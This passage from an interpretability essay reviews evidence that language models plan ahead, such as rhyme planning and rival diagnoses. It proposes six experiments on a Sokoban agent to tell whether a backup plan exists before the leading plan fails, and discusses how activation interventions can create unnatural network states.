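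Alternatives can also appear in a model's output without being candidates in its hidden state. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) maps how the final answer depends on each token in the text. In some texts, several answers remain possible up to a certain token, and after it the model nearly always gives the same one. Before that token, the model may be holding several answers in its hidden state, or it may not have worked out any yet.

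### Planned rhymes

The best evidence that an ordinary language model represents a specific future word comes from poetry. In 2025, Anthropic examined how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that the model represented words that rhyme with "grab it" at the line break, then wrote the second line to end in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" in the model's activations, it wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

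The model must have been using its representation of "rabbit", since removing it changed the whole line. But the new ending doesn't by itself show that the model had already represented "habit" at the line break, because it still had an entire line to write and could have found another rhyme in that time. The result fits reweighting if "habit" was already represented, but it is closer to commit-and-undo if the model searched for "habit" only after the researchers had undone its first choice.

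A medical example from the same research gives better evidence that a model can represent two candidates at once, because the alternative was visible before the researchers suppressed the leading one. They described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain and had the model suggest one more symptom to ask about. Its activations mainly represented pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but also gallbladder disease. When the researchers suppressed the representation of pre-eclampsia, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. However, this is a single case, and it involves diagnoses rather than plans.

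Rhyme planning seems to be common. *What's the plan?* (2026) calls the Claude study qualitative and introduces simpler tests that work on many models. In these tests, changing a model's activations in advance can change which rhyme it produces or which answer it gives to a question. This confirms that models prepare for words they haven't written yet, but preparing only one candidate would be enough to explain the results.

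In all these experiments, the researchers chose when and how much to weaken the planned word. The results show what the model can do once its plan is gone, but not what would cause it to drop "rabbit" without intervention.

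## Experiments that can tell reweighting from commit-and-undo

Neither the rhyme experiments nor the backtrack level in Sokoban shows whether the second plan existed before the first one failed. The six tests below could answer this question, at least in small networks. They are new proposals, although researchers have already run parts of several.

All six experiments use levels on which one box has two routes to its target. Route A looks better at first but fails partway. Route B splits from route A at a fork and reaches the target. The agent gets thinking steps, so nothing moves on the board while the plan changes. Otherwise route A would weaken simply because the network erases each move once the agent has made it. As before, a and b are the strengths of routes A and B.

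| Test | Reweighting | Commit-and-undo | Single-plan editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read A and B separately | B extends past the fork while A leads | Nothing of B until A is gone | One route at all times |
| 2. Erase B just before the switch | The switch fails or comes late | No effect | No effect |
| 3. Block the failure signal; cut the inhibition | Either may save A, depending on what weakens it | Only blocking the signal saves A | Blocking the signal stops the repair |
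| 4. Wall off B while A leads | b falls before the switch | The network switches to B, then meets the wall | No effect unless the repair uses that square |
| 5. Make B longer | The switch takes equally long | The switch takes longer | The time depends on how many squares change |
| 6. Compare the rise of B with the fall of A | B is strong before A falls | Both are weak in between | B's squares replace A's, and the total stays steady |

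### Reading the two routes separately

In the Sokoban network, path channels already give each route its own value, but adding them up without correcting for their spatial shifts and signs could cancel out a weak rival route. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the channels are shifted by up to a few squares from the board squares they describe, and they estimated each channel's shift by regression. Some channels also represent a planned move as a negative value.

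Networks whose channels people can't already read need probes, and probes trained on the agent's actual moves learn to ignore rejected routes. Researchers could avoid this by writing route A into the hidden state on some runs, route B on others, both on some and neither on the rest. They would then let the network run for a tick and train a separate yes-or-no probe for each route. Where people can already read the path channels, routes that appear there early in a level but that the agent never takes are more natural examples.

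A probe might still learn to recognize an open corridor instead of a plan to use it. The control is to test the probe on an equally open corridor that no box can enter. If it still predicts a route there, it is detecting the layout rather than a plan.

The next step is an index of how strongly both routes are present at once. Let a be the average activation on the squares that only A uses, divided by its usual value on levels where A is the only route, and define b in the same way. The index is then

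C = min(a, b)

C resembles the index that Dekleva and colleagues used for monkeys, but is simpler. Their index roughly equals the smaller of two proximities, both based on absolute distances from known plans. An ordinary classifier can be very confident about a state that is far from every known plan but slightly nearer to one of them. C is near zero for a state that contains neither route.

Calibrating the index requires states known to contain either one plan or two. Levels with only one open route supply the single-plan states. To create the dual states, researchers can take a run with plan A alone and add plan B's values from a matching run, scaled to different strengths. The weaker versions show how weak a competing plan the index can detect. The monkey study's simulations could not show this because they used plans of equal strength.

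Suppose that on single-route levels, the absent route has an average reading of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the readings follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 0.132 wrongly flags 5% of these runs. A real rival adds its own strength to the reading:

| Rival's true strength | Average reading | Runs above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 26% |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 64% |
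| 0.15 | 0.20 | 91% |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 99% |

With these invented numbers, a negative result would be evidence against rivals of strength 0.15 or more, but only weak evidence against a rival of 0.05. A positive result can also be ambiguous. If 26% of runs exceed the threshold, every run may contain a faint rival, or about 22% of runs may contain a strong one. The separate readings would distinguish these cases, because strong rivals in a few runs produce a second cluster of high values.

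Taufeeque and colleagues came close to this test on the level with two equal routes, where they read both routes from the channels in a single run. They did not calibrate an index, and they did not report the second route's strength during the detour on the backtrack level.

### Erasing the rival

A rival plan B might be visible in the activations without influencing the switch away from A. To test this, researchers could erase B shortly before A fails by replacing its activations with the values that the same squares have on boards where no route crosses them, which is gentler than setting them to zero. Under reweighting, the network would then have to rebuild B, so the switch should be delayed by roughly the time B takes to form. Erasing only part of B would show how much of it the network had kept. If erasing the first move delays the switch but erasing the rest does not, the network was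 relying only on the first move.

The erasure must be timed carefully because the box and the target are still on the board, so the extension kernels start rebuilding B at the next tick. If researchers erase B too early, it is back before the network needs it, and a network that reweights looks like one that commits and undoes. If they keep erasing it for too long, B can't appear whichever explanation is correct. A reasonable compromise is to stop erasing at the tick when A begins to fall in an undisturbed run.

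Erasing B also removes any inhibition it exerts on A, so A may lead for longer. Researchers should therefore measure how long B takes to become complete after A falls, not after the erasure.

The main control is to erase equally strong activations elsewhere. Rodrigues and Kang show why this matters. They analyzed the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on Sudoku with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Removing the 50 most active features lowered cell accuracy by 3.63 percentage points, and removing 50 random features lowered it by 3.40, so the first drop alone is weak evidence that the most active features are especially important. In a version with a different training method, the losses were 29.64 and 29.63 points.

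They also froze parts of the hidden state instead of deleting them. When they stopped updating the high-level state after an early round, cell accuracy fell by 9.1 points, while freezing the low-level state had almost no effect. In Sokoban, freezing B's squares while A leads would stop B from growing without removing what is already there.

If the first test finds no rival, erasure can still help check the readout. Researchers can replace the activations on B's squares in all 96 channels, including those nobody understands, and in the LSTM memory. If B still appears at the usual time, the network probably did not store it on those squares. The control matters even more here, because replacing every channel also removes information about walls and floor.

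A negative result means less when there was hardly anything to erase, as in the soft-thinking test by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, where the mixtures contained very little of the runner-up. The nearest experiment in Sokoban is by Bush and colleagues, who suppressed the leading route and encouraged the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues don't report erasing a losing route before a switch.

### Blocking the failure signal and cutting the inhibition

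Taufeeque and colleagues have tried both halves of the third test, but on different levels. They made the wall values positive on the backtrack level and cut the inhibition on the level with equal routes. It would be more informative to run all four combinations on one level:

| | Inhibition intact | Inhibition cut |
|---|---|---|
| Failure signal intact | The normal switch | Does A still fall? |
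| Failure signal blocked | Does A survive? | Do both routes survive? |

If either mechanism can remove A by itself, blocking only one changes nothing, and A survives only when both are blocked (the lower right cell). We would then wrongly conclude from two separate experiments, each blocking one mechanism, that neither matters.

This test identifies what weakens A, not whether B already exists. A network with a complete B in reserve might still need a failure signal before B can win, so blocking the signal would stop the switch just as it does under commit-and-undo. We can learn more about B by cutting the inhibition while A leads. If inhibition suppresses B at the fork, B should start to grow as soon as it stops.

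The existing wall intervention gave the route new support inside the wall. Researchers could avoid this by giving the wall squares the values they had just before the route arrived. For comparison, they should make the same change at walls that A doesn't touch. They should also cut the inhibition only at the fork, because changing the weights affects every box on the board.

The experiment should measure what happens to the whole route. In their test on 512 levels, Taufeeque and colleagues counted an intervention as successful if the square next to the wall kept its activation. This is good evidence about how the signal spreads locally, but the rest of the route could still have collapsed later, or the network could have switched to another route.

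### Changing the rival's route while it is losing

In the fourth test, researchers add a wall to route B while A still leads, like the closing door in the earlier example. If b doesn't fall before the switch, the network may have a stale estimate of B or no route B. The first test can distinguish these cases.

Researchers could place the wall one, four or eight squares past the fork. If b responds only when the wall is one square away, the network is evaluating the first move or two, not the whole route. The kernels carry information at most three squares per tick, so a wall nine squares away can't affect the fork through them in fewer than three ticks. A separate pathway shares averages and maximum values across the whole board, which could indicate that something has changed, but not where.

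A new wall on neither route is therefore an essential control, especially because small changes to the board can change which plan this network chooses for no obvious reason. Researchers should also avoid reading b right beside the new wall, because the network puts negative values there whether or not it has planned a route.

Opening a shortcut on B is a weaker version of the test. The path channels don't record a route's length, so b might stay the same even if the network holds B and keeps updating it.

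Bush and colleagues added walls during a level, but the walls blocked the leading route, and they decoded the plan only after the last tick of each move. They describe the new routes as forming over the following moves. This fits the agent building a new plan after the failure slightly better than it fits a finished rival plan taking over at once. But their probe would not have detected a weak rival beforehand, so the delay could also be the time the rival needed to become strong enough to detect.

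### Timing the switch

If m squares of B are still missing when A starts to fail, and B grows by r squares per tick, the switch should take

T = T₀ + m/r

where T₀ is the time needed to weaken A and settle the choice. Under reweighting, m is zero however long B is. Under commit-and-undo, m is nearly the full length of B.

Taufeeque and colleagues report that routes on a 20 × 20 level grew 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target in the "first four steps". The picture they cite shows the fourth tick, so "steps" probably means ticks rather than moves. If so, r is between 7/4 = 1.75 and 10/4 = 2.5 squares per tick. At that rate, a missing route of 12 squares would take 4.8 to 6.9 ticks to grow from one end, or half as long from both. On the level with two equal routes, the network took four ticks to choose between routes that were already visible.

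| Length of B | Missing, grows from one end | Missing, grows from both ends | Already complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 squares | 1.6–2.3 ticks | 0.8–1.1 ticks | about 4 ticks |
| 8 squares | 3.2–4.6 ticks | 1.6–2.3 ticks | about 4 ticks |
| 12 squares | 4.8–6.9 ticks | 2.4–3.4 ticks | about 4 ticks |

The first two columns of times exclude T₀, and the last column is T₀ alone. A single level with a 12-square rival is therefore weak evidence. Growth from one end takes five to seven ticks, which is close to the four ticks for choosing between two existing routes, and growth from both ends could be even faster than that choice. The increase with length is more informative. Going from 4 to 12 squares adds 3.2 to 4.6 ticks if B grows from one end, 1.6 to 2.3 if it grows from both, and nothing if B is already complete. Researchers would need many levels to detect a difference of about two ticks.

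These estimates are rough. If "steps" means moves, the 12-square route takes 14 to 21 ticks from one end, and the test becomes much easier. Growth might also be slower than it looks, because the kernels that respond to boxes and targets cover a 9 × 9 window and can immediately mark squares up to four away. If they marked four of the squares this way, the rest grew at only 0.75 to 1.5 squares per tick, and a 12-square route that restarts at a fork would need 8 to 16 ticks. The four ticks for choosing are also uncertain, because both routes were still growing during that time.

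The architecture sets a firmer limit, because a route can't grow by more than three squares per tick from each end. A 12-square route therefore takes at least four ticks to build from one end, or two from both. If route B goes from absent to complete in a single tick, the network must already have stored it somewhere the readout missed.

Bush and colleagues measured something similar with their own network. They built levels with a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and a second target at its entrance with a second box beside it. Pushing the second box onto the nearby target is tempting but seals off the corridor. They tested 80 levels for each corridor length. To solve at least half, the agent needed no thinking steps for corridors of 2 squares, one for 6, two for 10 and three for 14. Each additional thinking step therefore corresponded to four more squares, or 1.33 per tick,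 which lies between the two readings of "four steps".

The corridor levels also show how the timing test can mislead. The agent took longer to change its plan in longer corridors, as commit-and-undo predicts. But in the examples that Bush and colleagues illustrate, the network built the new path back towards the corridor's entrance while the agent still planned the tempting push, and the plan changed when the path reached the entrance. A rival plan that grows while the first plan is still ahead therefore produces the same dependence on length if timing starts at the beginning of the level.

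To avoid this, researchers can give B enough thinking steps to finish growing, then block A with a wall and start timing when the wall appears. If the delay still increases with the length of B, the network had not finished B in advance. The levels should have the same A, fork and number of turns in B, because the network extends straight lines more strongly than turns. B should also be short enough that its activation doesn't fade. Single-plan editing requires a separate comparison that varies the length of the local detour around the wall while keeping B the same.

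The timing test has the advantage of needing no readout. Researchers can let the agent move after different numbers of thinking steps and record which route it takes.

### Which comes first, the rise or the fall?

In the sixth test, researchers track a and b at every tick and record the value at which they are equal. In the earlier numerical example, this crossing value was 1.0 under reweighting, 0 under commit-and-undo and 0.5 under editing. In the toy version of the backtrack level, the rival's first move has a strength of 0.4 − 0.5x when the leader's strength is x. The two are equal at x = 0.4/1.5, or about 0.27. A low but positive crossing value would therefore fit the mixed account, in which the rival's first move recovers as the leader weakens.

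Averaging over runs that switch plans at different ticks can make commit-and-undo look like reweighting, so researchers should measure the switch in each run before combining the results. They also need to record every tick, because the gap between dropping one plan and adopting the next may last only one or two.

The readout may also create an apparent gap between the plans. If the network moves B from long-term to short-term channels during the switch, a readout of the short-term channels alone shows a period with no plan. Levels on which A succeeds are a good control because any rise in b there is unrelated to a switch.

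The order of events doesn't establish a cause. B may rise first because it is displacing A, or because both respond to the same failure signal and B responds faster. Taufeeque and colleagues' pictures of the backtrack level show only a few separate ticks, too few to find a crossing.

### When an intervention creates an unnatural state

Erasing or planting a route can put a network into a state that it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with geometry. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre.

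Now let the coordinates be the strengths of A and B in a network where the two inhibit each other. Planting B at full strength next to A creates this state. The race between the planted routes of 13 and 7 squares has the same weakness.

Grant and colleagues found such departures with several common kinds of intervention. Some are harmless because the unusual part of the state doesn't affect later layers. Others are *pernicious* because they activate pathways the network doesn't normally use, and these pathways may produce the result the researchers expected.

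It is hard to tell the two apart, because nobody knows which pathways an ordinary network uses. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models. Each added unit computes

activation = max(0, u · x − threshold)

where x is the activity in a later layer and u is a chosen direction. They set the threshold just above the highest value that occurred on any of their test prompts, so the units stayed silent and the models answered as before. Then they ran about 1.4 million interventions and switched the pathways off to see which successes depended on them.

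The distance between an edited state and the nearest natural states was a poor warning that an edit had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. On a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", the distance was larger for a wrong-mechanism success than for a genuine one only 21% to 46% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of pathway, compared with 50% by chance. Successes that relied on a hidden pathway therefore tended to look *more* normal at the place of the edit.

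This is a problem for tools that rely on distance. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analyzing reward models, flags an edited activation if it is more than 2 from normal runs in Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each direction normally varies. It then labels the flagged edit pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference. But Liu and Chen found Mahalanobis distance inconsistent across models and tasks, and erasing a rival that the network really uses should also have a large effect.

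Liu and Chen propose a check on the later layers instead. They repeat the edited run while keeping every later unit within the range it has on natural runs that give the same answer. Then they calculate

loss = max(0, edited margin − restricted margin) / typical margin

where the margin is how strongly the model favours its answer. If the margin falls from 6 to 1 and a typical margin is 5, the loss is 1, and the edit probably worked through activity that doesn't occur naturally. When the hidden pathways pushed single units out of their normal range, this check ranked the wrong-mechanism successes correctly 82% to 100% of the time.

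It did much worse when every unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. On the three larger models, the figure fell to between 39% and 70%. Moving the activations towards similar natural states beforehand raised it to between 73% and 85% in some cases but left it near chance in others. Rival plans belong to this category, because "down" and "right" are each normal at full strength, but both at once for the same box may not be.

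The danger also depends on how researchers choose the edit. Distributed alignment search trains an edit to produce a desired answer. Liu and Chen trained such edits on the "he" or "she" task in models with hidden pathways. When those pathways pushed units out of range, 81% to 100% of the successful edits relied mainly on the pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits showed signs of out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful edits showed these signs for one type of trained edit on a grammar task. An edit that researchers specify in advance is therefore safer than one they optimize until the network switches plans.

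In Sokoban, changing the board is better than changing activations where both would answer the question, as in the fourth and fifth tests. Each board is then an ordinary one, although the network never saw walls appear during training. Where an activation edit is necessary, researchers should take its values from the network's own runs. They can also vary the edit's size, because a delay in the switch that grows steadily as they erase 25%, 50% and 100% of B is more convincing than an effect that appears only with an extreme edit.

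### Which results would settle the question

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, recommends relying on a pattern of interventions rather than a single one. Restoring an activation should bring the behaviour back, removing it should destroy the behaviour, and both effects should hold on new examples.

If the network is reweighting plans, plan B should extend past the fork in individual runs while plan A still leads. Erasing B should delay the switch, and the switch should take equally long whatever B's length. If B's weight, b, also responds to a distant wall before the switch, the network is still evaluating B. Reweighting may or may not require the failure signal.

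Commit-and-undo requires the opposite results. Some of these are negative results, which count only if the calibrated index could have detected a reasonably faint rival. The positive evidence would be that A survives when researchers block the failure signal, both routes are weak during the switch, and longer versions of B take longer to appear after A fails. The plan should also resume growing from an earlier choice. If it resumes at the obstacle instead and most of the later moves survive, single-plan editing is the better explanation.

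The mixed account of the backtrack level shares some predictions with reweighting and some with commit-and-undo. There should be no route past the fork, and the switch should need a failure signal and take longer when B is longer. But the crossing should be above zero, and cutting the inhibition at the fork should let B start growing early. Erasing B's activation would have no effect, because the turn kernel supports B's first move at every tick. Blocking the kernel's input at the fork until A has fallen should delay B by only a tick or so, while blocking it permanently should prevent the switch.

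A network could also store an estimate of B's value without storing the route, as recursive best-first search does. Changing the estimate would alter when the network switches to B, but not how long it takes to build B afterwards.

Agreement between tests is weaker evidence when they can all fail for the same reason. The first, second and sixth tests depend on knowing where the network represents B. If B is in a channel that nobody has identified, all three can wrongly point to commit-and-undo. The timing test doesn't have this problem when researchers score it by the agent's moves, so if it conflicts with the others, that is a reason to look for a hidden copy of B.

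The same network may also reweight on some levels and backtrack on others. To check this, researchers could make a series of levels between the equal-routes level and the backtrack level, varying how strongly the fork favours A, and measure how many squares of B exist when A begins to fail. If that number rises steadily as the fork favours A less, the network would be doing both.
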